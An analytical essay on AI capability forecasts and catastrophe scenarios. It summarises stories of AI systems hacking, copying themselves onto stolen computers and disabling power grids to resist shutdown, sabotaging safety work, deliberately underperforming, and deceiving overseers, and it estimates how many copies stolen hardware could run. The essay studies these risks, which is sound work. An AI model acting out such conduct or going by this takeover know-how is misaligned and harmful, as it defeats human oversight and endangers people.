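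A survey that used the governments' text would solve this problem, though respondents would have to read several pages before answering. Scenario writers would still have to choose between a loose description, which respondents may give a misleadingly high probability, and a precise one, which will almost certainly be wrong in some detail.

### What events have already overtaken

Some entries in the lower profiles are already out of date, four years before their deadline. METR's 27-hour horizon means the best models complete well over half of its day-long software tasks, which is more than LEAP's slow profile describes for 2030. They have not reached the moderate profile, in which models complete almost all five-day jobs. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, so the comparison overstates the models' abilities.

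AI has advanced further in mathematics. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and in the slowest British trajectory it is "limited at producing novel insights". Neither description fits a year in which an AI model and a mathematician together proved the Riemann hypothesis. However, mathematical results are unusually easy to check, and the descriptions may still hold for sciences that depend on experiments.

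This doesn't refute Slow Burn or Open Frontier as a whole, because progress in both slows only after 2028. A slowdown could still happen then, but it would leave AI more capable than the office described. The OECD's stall would also have to start from a higher level now than in February, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours.

One event in the Open Frontier scenario happened earlier than the scenario projected. The office published its scenarios on 15 June 2026, and less than a month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Like the rogue systems in the scenario, the agents coordinated without human direction, but they did not build up resources over time or survive discovery.

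The middle British trajectory may also be too early in having AI complete tasks that take a person a month or longer by 2030. METR's trends put the 50% horizon at a month in 2027 or 2028, but the trajectory assumes that errors are rare enough for people to trust the system. That requires a success rate above 50%, which could take considerably longer to reach.

These results are least relevant to the entry on robots. A model that can prove theorems and break into networks may still be unable to unload a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panellist choosing among LEAP's three descriptions today would have to decide how much this limitation matters, so two people who agreed about every ability could still choose different descriptions.

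## Catastrophe scenarios built on a profile

Steinhardt's four catastrophe stories are much shorter than the government scenarios, which describe whole societies. Each story follows a single chain of events to a disaster. All four start from the same capability profile, GPT2030++, so a reader can check which abilities each disaster depends on.

### The seven assumed abilities

Steinhardt assumed a system with at least these abilities:

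- superhuman programming and hacking
- superhuman persuasion
- superhuman skill at the conceptual side of protein design, which means producing good hypotheses and helping to plan experiments, but not carrying them out
- copying itself wherever it has enough computing power
- passing on what one copy learns to all the others
- thinking five times as fast as people
- human-level planning, decision-making and world-modelling (understanding how the world works and how it will respond)

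He had argued for the first six in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* and described them as roughly his median forecasts. He had not forecast the seventh, planning. In the earlier post, he wrote that models got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and he expected even GPT2030 to need regular resets. He added planning on the assumption that AI will eventually plan as well as humans, and thought this reasonable because he was asking for "merely" human-level performance. His median date for a system as capable as GPT2030++ was 2035, five years after GPT2030.

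Kokotajlo, commenting on the earlier post, expected long-term autonomy to arrive much more easily. He predicted that once a model could work reliably for a day of its own time on many different tasks, it would very quickly learn to work for weeks, months and years. If so, scenarios would hardly need a separate assumption about planning. METR's 27-hour time horizon doesn't show whether he was right, because it is for software tasks and a 50% success rate.

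The scenarios treat two other abilities as more certain than Steinhardt's forecast did. He had written only that GPT2030 could become a superhuman manipulator and that it was "potentially" superhuman at protein engineering. His evidence on proteins was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes better than people can. He expected developers to train language models on similar data, because customers would value a model that could both edit a protein and explain the change. But predicting a protein's shape is a different task from designing a protein that does something new in a living body.

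### The four stories

In the information story, a user asks the model to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Training has given the model a drive to seek information. As the model continues the pattern of its own output, this drive overwhelms its safety training. It hacks into other computers to run more copies of itself. It predicts that people will try to shut it down, and disables power grids and communications to stop them.

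The competition scenario takes months or years. Companies hand business decisions to AI and make it as ruthless as they can without causing obvious trouble. One company makes its AI too ruthless, and the AI sets out to eliminate all competitors. The AI develops cheap household robots with a hidden weapon and takes over once people have bought hundreds of millions of them.

In the cyberattack scenario, a government uses AI against a single target. The AI puts smaller versions of itself on hijacked machines, and some of those versions lose the restriction to that target. The unrestricted versions spread fastest. They infect a large share of the world's computers and phones, then take over every replacement device.

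In the pathogen scenario, terrorists steal a model with a deep understanding of biology and recruit a few trained biologists. After two years of work, they have a virus that could kill a significant fraction of humanity.

Removing one ability at a time shows how much each story depends on it:

| Story | Most important abilities | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Hacking, copying, planning | Without hacking or copying, the model stays on the computers it started with. Without planning, it keeps collecting facts and does not prepare for a shutdown. |
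| Competition | Planning, persuasion | Without planning, the AI makes ruthless decisions but has no long-term plot. Without persuasion, owners and regulators are more likely to intervene. |
| Cyberattack | Hacking, copying | Without superhuman hacking, repairs can catch up with the infection. Without planning, much of the story survives, because the versions that spread best come to dominate anyway. |
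| Pathogen | Protein design | Without it, the terrorists have only existing biological knowledge. Without planning, little changes, because people plan the attack. |

The information and competition stories, in which the AI turns against people on its own initiative, therefore depend on the added planning ability. The forecast for GPT2030 would not support the information story, because three weeks at five times human speed is 105 days of human-equivalent work, and GPT2030 was expected to need a reset after several such days. The competition story also requires robotics and chemical engineering, which are not on the list.

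One reader objected that a model with 100 million users would have thousands of users like the person in the information story. Many similar incidents would then happen at about the same time, which would make an early warning more likely but also give the model more chances to succeed.

### What the experts said

Steinhardt asked two biologists about the pathogen story. They thought it might be possible but leaned towards thinking the exact version was infeasible, because the terrorists could not test successive designs on people, as drug developers usually have to. They considered other routes to a virus that kills 1% to 10% of the world's population more feasible, though still very uncertain. Steinhardt left out the details to avoid giving anyone ideas. He also noted that laboratories able to design new organisms took many years to build up their equipment and unwritten know-how, which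 a model can't supply by reasoning alone.

A computer security researcher was very unsure how many machines an AI could infect. The Slammer worm once spread to many computers very quickly, but security has improved since then. Systems engineers doubted that a large model would run well on hijacked home computers. They estimated that it would need about 1,000 times as much computing power there as on specialised chips, and one thought each token might take a second or more.

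After these conversations, Steinhardt moderately lowered his estimate of the overall risk. He ranked the competition and cyberattack stories as most plausible, followed by the information story and then the pathogen story. He did not report checking the competition story with experts, so it may rank high partly because nobody looked for the obstacles.

He gave each story, or "something like" it, a 3% to 20% chance of being possible if a system such as GPT2030++ exists. For a story to come true, a system would also have to attempt it and succeed. If the four chances were independent, the chance that at least one story is possible would be between 11% and 59%. But the stories share assumptions, especially about hacking, so the chance is probably lower.

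### How many copies could run on stolen computers?

The information story needs thousands of copies, and Steinhardt worked out how much computing power the model would have to steal to run them. He started with GPT-4, which he thought used about 10¹² FLOP for each token, and allowed GPT2030++ up to 100 times as much:

- One token takes 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- A person thinks at about 4 tokens a second, so a copy at human speed needs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
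- Computing power of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second therefore runs 2,500 copies.

These copies would do about 50 years of thinking in a week. The rate of 4 tokens a second is half what Steinhardt had used for GPT2030. At the earlier rate, the same hardware would run only 1,200 copies.

The model would need 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 2023 CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, had at least 3,500. Gaining control of 30% of its chips would have been enough.

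Home computers are a much poorer source. A botnet is a network of machines that a hacker controls without their owners' knowledge. The table compares possible sources and applies the engineers' 1,000-fold loss to everything outside a data centre:

| Source | FLOP per second | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100 chips in a data centre | 10¹⁸ | 2,500 |
| Botnet of 10 million older computers | 3 × 10¹⁵ | Fewer than one |
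| Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, at its peak | 10¹⁸ | 2 or 3 |
| Botnet of 10 million computers in 2030, of which 3 million have AI chips | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 225 |

The last row generously assumes that the hacker uses all the computing power of the AI chips, whereas Steinhardt assumed 10% for the older computers. With the same share in 2030, there would be only about 22 copies. At a second per token, each copy would also think several times more slowly than a person, so the model would lose the speed advantage in its profile.

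Steinhardt suggested that a very capable hacker might build a larger botnet than any before, or that the AI might run smaller versions of itself. More efficient models would help too. His upper limit was 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, about six times his median for 2030. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs at most 6 × 10¹¹, so the same stolen hardware could run more than 160 times as many copies of a model like GPT-5, but these would be much less capable than GPT2030++.

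He also considered a simpler plot in which the model hacks the data centre where it already runs, which could hold millions of copies of the model. He rejected this plot because he expected the data centre's safeguards to detect the attempt. OpenAI's agents broke into one of the company's own research clusters in July 2026, but a security alert exposed them, which supports his expectation.

### Danger from inside the company

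In AI 2027, the AI has no need to steal computers. The fictional company OpenBrain gives each generation of AI more hardware and responsibility, because each one speeds up the research that produces the next:

| System | Date in the scenario | New abilities | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Very good at helping with AI research | OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster |
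| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly as good as top experts at running experiments | Progress triples, and Chinese spies steal the weights |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Superhuman coding, with thoughts and memories that people can't read directly | People need several days to check one day of its work |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better than any human at AI research | It sabotages safety work and designs a successor loyal to itself |
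| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond human researchers, and quick to surpass experts in other fields | It wins the trust of the company and the government |

Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks but can check honesty only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 learns to value progress in AI research and to treat its rules as obstacles. It also runs the company's cybersecurity. Researchers notice that it performs better on some safety tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been putting some effort into doing those tasks badly. A whistleblower tells the press, but a joint committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

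The officials gradually give Agent-5 more authority because its advice is excellent. It persuades the American military to build new weapons against China, while China's AI urges Beijing to do the same against the United States. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty under which a joint successor replaces them. People believe this successor serves both countries, but it inherits the two AIs' own goals. It fills much of the world with robot factories and in mid-2030 kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company slows down and people remain in control.

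AI 2027 also considers whether its plot would change if the AIs were weaker in two ways. Agent-5 is far better at politics than any person, but AI 2027 says the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already want to believe that it is safe. It would matter much more if the AIs that automate research still thought in mostly honest English. People could then notice their bad intentions far more easily, and the story would probably be more hopeful.

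In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares AI 2027 with the well-known scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, an AI called Sable escapes and spreads a disease so that desperate people will give it resources to find a cure. Barak finds AI 2027 much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and takes place in believable institutions.

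Barak thinks current models are able to plan. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry; the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. His doubts are about motive. Today's models may cheat at a task or break rules to complete it, but he sees little sign that they pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. If that remains true, a company can use one model to monitor another without much fear that they will conspire.

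The Hugging Face break-in partly fits this view, since the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. But hundreds of them cooperated in ways nobody had authorised. They were all working on similar tasks, so the incident does not show whether a model assigned to monitor them would have joined in.

### Abilities that a takeover would need

A writer can also work backwards from the catastrophe. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took a list of abilities from earlier theories of AI takeover and asked whether the language models of the time had them. He wrote the risk as

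R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7),

where P_T is the probability that an AI could take over and depends on six abilities. P_K is the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results, and depends on its goals. Baum left the formula without numbers, because nobody knows how the abilities combine. An AI might, for example, use persuasion to get a password and make up for weak hacking. He also warned that the list might be incomplete and that some items might be unnecessary.

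He found some evidence of all six abilities but large gaps in most of them. The most serious was strategy, which he considered arguably the most important. GPT-4 couldn't even write a simple sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. One of its attempts became "Survive to both need we". Much has changed since then:

| Characteristic | Baum's finding in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
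| C1: improving its own intelligence | Models improved themselves only in narrow areas, and people drove progress | AI speeds up research at leading companies, but people still direct it |
| C2: strategy | Poor even at simple planning | Agents kept up an unauthorised hacking campaign for days, though they never corrected a basic false assumption |
| C3: manipulating people | Some ability to deceive, mostly in games and anecdotes | AI out-argues elite debaters, but most of the effect on opinion fades |
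| C4: hacking | A tool for human hackers | Agents have broken into a real company without human direction |
| C5: developing technology | A research assistant that often invented facts | Major results in mathematics, but no sign of AI developing weapons or surveillance systems for itself |
| C6: economic productivity | Useful, with uncertain profits | Large gains in software work, but no ability to run an economy without people |
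| C7: dangerous goals | Unclear | Agents break rules to complete tasks, but there is no clear evidence of a goal of taking over |

The change is greatest in hacking. Baum had reasoned that models needed further abilities before they could carry out cyber operations by themselves, which they now do. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that AI has found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and that in October 2026 it solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics. The mathematics results are strong evidence of research ability, but they don't show that AI can do work that requires a laboratory or a factory.

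Baum concluded that the models of 2024 were far from able to take over and probably didn't justify drastic regulation. He recommended watching the seven characteristics for warning signs, which he said might justify stronger measures such as halting development until the danger had passed. By that standard, hacking, planning and AI's role in its own development are all warning signs now. His 2024 evidence is no longer reassuring, although these abilities still fall short of what a takeover would require.

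He also thought that language models might add to the danger mainly as components of broader AI systems. Today's agents are such systems, so assessing the model alone would miss some of what the agents can do.

### Detail, obstacles and defences

Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. An insider's login, a 6–4 vote and a sham treaty help a reader picture the events of AI 2027, but all three together are no more likely than the least likely one. Steinhardt called his own stories too specific to be likely. His phrase "something like it" reduces the problem but leaves unclear how different the events could be and still count.

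AI 2027 accepts this drawback. Its team tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out the decisions of companies and governments. The scenario's website says that being concrete revealed questions the team would otherwise have missed, and that specific predictions let others judge later who was right. It also acknowledges that describing a superhuman AI's strategy is like trying to predict the moves of a much better chess player.

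Concrete scenarios let people look for obstacles, which often makes the danger look smaller. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND team, starts from the hypothesis that no scenario could show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat. The team found that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people, far more than the few thousand needed to revive the species.

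But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, though an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but deliberately producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could. The researchers had expected to rule out such scenarios, so pessimism alone does not explain these findings.

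Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the exact method hardly matters once people have lost control. An AI that ruled the world would not need to hurry and could try one method after another. This is a good answer to doubts about any single weapon, but it assumes that the AI has already won control. A scenario has to account for the abilities the AI would need to do that and the people who might stop it.

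A profile can make that explanation too easy. Assuming that an AI is better than people at every cognitive task also assumes away any obstacle that cleverness could overcome. GPT2030 had uneven skills and needed frequent supervision, which gave people specific weaknesses to exploit. Steinhardt lists no weaknesses for GPT2030++, although the terrorists in his scenario still spend two years in the laboratory.

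In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He thinks the scenario gives the AI extraordinary technology while human defences barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters against disease. He doubts that a biological attack would wipe people out as neatly as it does in the story, though he does not expect them to win cleanly.

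Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin that reality would probably be messier, perhaps more like a war, and says the team kept the ending simple to save space. He also agrees that slower progress would leave more time to build defences. But in the scenario every leading AI works against people, so there is no friendly AI to build the filters. He challenges Buterin to write an alternative story and predicts that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defences before the hostile AIs can interfere.

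Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, goes further in the same discussion, arguing that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan we can think of, so showing that one plan would fail proves little. He may be right, but then no obstacle could count against the scenario, and the argument depends entirely on whether such an AI will exist and be hostile.

Tom Davidson thinks people could catch an AI that deliberately neglected defences. Employees could ask it for the 50 most promising projects and have human experts draw up their own list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that people rarely agree on which omissions are suspicious. He compares the AI to OpenAI, which could do more to avoid gaining too much power, but public concern hasn't forced it to. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, points out that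 a company's staff have more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts that the outcome could differ if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expects the leaders to trust it.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much a short lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. At Agent-4's 50-fold research speed, six months equals 25 years of ordinary progress in algorithms, unless diminishing returns set in first. Davidson thinks six months would matter much less, because a takeover and the defences against it would both require years of physical construction. Faster thinking shortens that work only as far as robots, factories and supplies allow.

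## How forecasters express uncertainty

How much a six-month lead would matter depends on quantities nobody knows well, such as how quickly an AI could build factories. The entries in a capability profile are uncertain too, and forecasters have no common way of stating how uncertain. Steinhardt gave a median and a range for each of his main numbers, while the British government described several futures without probabilities. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave probabilities for arrival dates, but only on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Each form leaves out something a reader may need:

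| Form | Example | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Median and interquartile range | Steinhardt: 1.8 million human-years of work, range 0.4 to 10 million | How far outside the range the true value might be |
| 90% interval | Epoch AI: 7 million human-equivalent workers, interval 400,000 to 300 million | Which input makes the interval so wide |
| Full distribution over dates | Kokotajlo, early 2026: a 10% chance of AI matching top experts by 2027, 50% by 2030, and 90% only after 2050 | Whether the model behind it is sound |
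| Set of scenarios | Government Office for Science: five futures for 2030 | How likely each future is |
| Label on each part | Dean: "Uncertain but informed" | How large the error might be |
| Condition | Lifland and colleagues: dates if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible | How likely the condition is to hold |

Readers learn even less about a forecaster's uncertainty when the forecast is in ordinary words. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability Anthropic attached to its prediction. The company's phrase "we expect" suggests more than 50%, but some of its other statements sound weaker.

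When scenarios come without probabilities, readers may supply their own. Someone who treats the British government's five scenarios as equally likely gives the Take-Off trajectory a 20% chance and each of the two slower trajectories 40%, but only because the government wrote one scenario for Take-Off and two for each of the others.

Dean's labels don't show how an error in one part of his forecast affects another. His estimate of the number of copies assumes that 6% of computing power goes to AI researchers, but elsewhere he gives a range of 5% to 10%. At 10%, his estimate for the end of 2027 would rise from 600,000 copies to a million. He also warns that the last three of his five parts depend heavily on AI advancing as fast as it does in the scenario.

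### Ranges that span factors of ten

Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI's human-equivalent workers is 7 million, and the top of its interval is 750 times the bottom. For a range this wide, multiples are more useful than differences. The estimate could be about 18 times too high or 43 times too low, with a 5% chance of a larger error in each direction. The interval's midpoint, 150 million, is less informative because it is about 21 times the median and most of the probability lies well below it.

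Steinhardt's range for the training overhang is much narrower than Epoch AI's, with a top only 25 times its bottom, but he gave it a 50% chance of containing the true value, while Epoch AI's is a 90% interval. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval covers about 2.4 times as many factors of ten as a 50% interval, so Steinhardt's 90% interval would span a factor of about 2,600. He was therefore less certain than Epoch AI, as expected, since he was forecasting seven years ahead and Epoch AI was estimating what existing hardware could do. Cotra used a third convention for METR's time horizon, giving a range from her 20th to her 80th percentile.

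The median also isn't always the right number to use. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the average of Epoch AI's distribution is about 50 million workers, because a small chance of several hundred million raises it. The median of 7 million suits a writer describing a typical case, while the average is better for estimating expected damage if the writer thinks damage grows in proportion to the number of workers.

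A perfect count of OpenAI's chips would barely narrow the estimate, because other inputs are more uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the company's total stock of chips ran from 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a twofold difference. The number of tokens GPT-5 needed for an hour of human work varied tenfold, and the results from the two ways of defining a worker's output differed by even more.

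Steinhardt thought his ranges were probably too narrow because he had forecast only the main line of events. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something else happens, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, and that the true value then always falls outside his range. A range that would otherwise contain the true value 50% of the time would contain it only 40% of the time. He didn't estimate how large this effect was, so readers can't correct for it.

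### The median and the most likely year

The most likely year for an event can be well before the median date. In early 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030 because much of the probability was spread thinly over later decades.

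The tail is long because a milestone can't arrive before today but can arrive very late. AI Futures adds that computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, which stretches the tail. A tenfold increase in computing power takes 1.9 years if it grows by a factor of 3.4 each year, but 5.7 years if it grows by a factor of 1.5. The same uncertainty about how much computing power a milestone requires therefore covers three times as many years at the slower rate.

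AI 2027 shows how easily people confuse the two figures. Its title names the year its authors considered most likely, and many readers took it as a confident prediction. When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. The group's January 2026 response, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists several errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of 2027. Others compared the old most likely year with a new median, or attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the model's website had calculated from Lifland's estimates.

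In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, between two and three years later. Measuring the change from 2027, which was not his median, adds a year that does not reflect any change in his view. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame for this confusion, since it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

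According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. Making that description as prominent as the title would have prevented much of the confusion.

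Simulations produce a third figure, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value, which readers can mistake for a median. Suppose a project has four steps, each with an independent 30% chance of a long delay. The median outcome for each step is no delay, but the chance that all four steps avoid a delay is only 24%. A forecast that assumes the median outcome at every step will therefore usually be too early.

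A scenario writer who always picks the most likely outcome will include too few surprises. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland imagined an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Such a writer would never include it, although it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few such events. But any particular surprise would have been very unlikely, and including it would have made the scenario easier to criticize.

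AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because after that AI begins to speed up its own development. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything over the course of 2027. AI 2027 calls this pace roughly a median guess but says it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the change could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project explains that its tabletop exercises begin in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

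### Six abilities at once

Steinhardt described the first six abilities of GPT2030++ as roughly his median forecasts. It is tempting to conclude that a system with all six had about an even chance of existing by 2030. If each ability has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is

0.5⁶ = 1.6%.

It reaches 50% only if the abilities always arrive together. For the cases in between, we can give each ability a score that follows a bell curve, count the ability as present when its score is above average, and choose how strongly the scores are correlated:

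| Correlation between any two abilities | Chance of all six | Chance of two particular abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.6% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 40% |
| 1 (always together) | 50% | 50% |

Forecasters have good reason to expect a strong correlation between AI abilities. The same chips, algorithms and investment improve nearly all of them, and a chip shortage would hold them all back. Programming skill also helps directly with hacking, and the time horizons for the two have grown at similar rates.

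But the link isn't perfect. A model that gets better at programming doesn't automatically have the biological data needed to design proteins, and extra training has improved persuasion much less than coding. A high score on one entry may even make a high score on another less likely. A larger model is usually more skilled but slower, so a developer who reaches the forecast level of skill by building a very large model may miss the forecast speed.

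According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But a forecaster can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away if they doubt that the benchmarks measure the abilities that matter.

The table may understate the chance of having all six abilities on Steinhardt's list, because some are much more certain than others. For example, any model can be copied onto suitable hardware. If only three of the abilities are in doubt, the chance of having them all is still only 35% at a correlation of 0.8.

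For a risk scenario, this changes P(C), the probability that the system exists. A forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance if the system exists would calculate an overall risk of 5% when P(C) is 50%, but 2.7% when P(C) is 27%. A scenario should therefore list only the abilities it requires. Steinhardt's cyberattack scenario depends mainly on hacking and copying, so its probability falls much less than that of a scenario that needs the whole profile. The risk is also higher if one ability can substitute for another, as persuasion sometimes can for hacking.

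The date by which all the abilities exist is also later than the typical date for each one. If six abilities are independent and equally likely, each must have an 89% chance of existing before the full set has a 50% chance. The simplest solution is to forecast the complete system directly. Steinhardt did this for GPT2030++ and got a median of 2035, although part of the five-year delay from 2030 comes from the planning ability he added.

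### Forecasts with a condition

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". According to the post's subtitle, it looks like the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all". This wording leaves out both the condition and the probability, which encourages the misreading the group had corrected in January.

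To turn such a forecast into a statement about what will actually happen, a reader has to add the missing probability:

P(event) = P(no slowdown) × P(event | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(event | slowdown).

Suppose someone accepts a 50% chance of white-collar automation before 2028 if nobody slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. Their overall probability is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. Calculating P(C) for a risk scenario requires the overall probability.

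The condition still makes sense for readers deciding whether to slow AI down, because they need to know what would happen if they didn't. The November post urges companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development. If they did so and the new systems did not appear, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have held.

Stating the condition also cleared up an older ambiguity. Before August 2026, the group's supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for government action and other non-technical delays. The authors had given these delays little thought, and some had explicitly excluded them. Two people's earlier dates may therefore have differed partly because each person was answering a different question.

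### Allowing for errors in the model

A simulation can account for uncertainty in its inputs but not for the chance that its structure is wrong, so forecasters often adjust the result by judgement. In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

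One way to understand his adjustment is as a mixture of two forecasts. If he trusts the model with 80% probability, and otherwise expects a 20% chance by 2030, the result is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

The same weights give 80% for 2035 if his fallback forecast for that year is 40%. Halstead didn't publish such a calculation, but doing so would let critics ask whether 20% is a reasonable fallback or whether the model should get more weight.

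Lifland's experience with AI 2027 is a good argument for adjusting a model's results. Two versions of the timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. His own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model was flawed or left out important factors, and because other approaches pointed to later dates. The group later found mistakes that had made the model's dates too early, and Lifland was glad he had not just adopted its results.

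Forecasters can go wrong by assuming that unknown errors in their models always make their forecasts too early. Halstead wrote that unknown factors should move his median later, and Lifland also added time. Then METR reported how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. As the cautious forecasters had feared, the model contained a serious error, but the error seems to have made the forecast too slow.

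METR's estimate is uncertain, and at the low end of its range the model's error would be much smaller. Still, the episode is a reason to widen a distribution in both directions. Moving ten percentage points of probability from early arrival to later years only protects against predicting arrival too early.

General adjustments are also hard to criticise, because a forecaster can use "unknown factors" to move any result back towards what they already believed. It is easier to examine specific adjustments, such as those Lifland made in January 2026. He put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's estimate, but expert-level AI a year and a half earlier. He explained the second change by noting that the model left out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy. A critic can dispute how much that help matters. The group publishes the model's output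 alongside each author's final view, so readers can see how much of a forecast is judgement.

After the November surprise, Lifland and colleagues adjusted in another way, by keeping the old model but discarding every simulation that did not match the speed-up implied by METR's report. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. This method uses the new evidence but relies on a small, unusual set of simulations from a model that had just failed a test. When the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May, the dates were later. The February median probably depends on the filtered model, but the broad conclusion does not, because the group's simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

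## How earlier profiles compare with what happened

GPT2030 is a forecast for 2030, which is still three years away, but many of its predictions are specific enough to compare with the AI systems of December 2026. AI 2027 makes dated predictions for almost every month since April 2025, and several groups have checked them.

### GPT2030, item by item

| Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 | State in December 2026 | Verdict |
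|---|---|---|
| Programming: superhuman | The best public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks, but do worse on messy real work | Reached early on well-specified tasks |
| Hacking: superhuman | Two models got through a defended test network in every completed run, but nobody has compared them with elite human teams | Probably reached, if "superhuman" means better than most professionals |
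| Mathematics: better than most professionals at proving clearly stated theorems | Olympiad gold standard in 2025, proofs of famous open problems in 2026 | Reached early |
| Speed: 5 times human (range 0.5 to 20) | About 12 times human at 100 tokens a second | Above the median, inside the range |
| Optional speed: 125 times human | Companies sell faster modes, but delays between chips hold ordinary servers to about 25 times | Not yet shown |
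| Volume of work: 1.8 million human-years from the training hardware | Roughly 3 to 17 million, if one token of output equals one token of thought | Probably reached, depending on how one counts |
| Autonomy: several human-equivalent days between resets | 27 hours of skilled work at 50% success, on software tasks with checkable answers | Reached on some tasks |
| Shared learning: 2,500 human-years a day | Users produce more than enough text, but deployed models don't learn from it day by day | Not reached |
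| New kinds of data, such as brain scans and network traffic | Developers disclose little about their training data, and Steinhardt named no test | Can't yet be judged |
| Robots: a 40% chance that a general-purpose model can assemble a scale-replica Ferrari | The deadline has not passed | Can't yet be judged |

The mathematics forecast was much too cautious. Metaculus forecasters had a median forecast of 2028 for an Olympiad gold medal. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported came sixteen months later, in November 2026.

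Steinhardt also described an exact test, which he gave GPT2030 a 50% chance of passing. The model and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego are given five theorems picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. To pass, the model has to prove more of them than the median professor, and be faster than the median on those it proves. Nobody seems to have run this test, but a current model would very likely pass. The famous proofs by AI models don't quite settle the question, because developers say less about the problems their models fail to solve, and a random draw would count those too.

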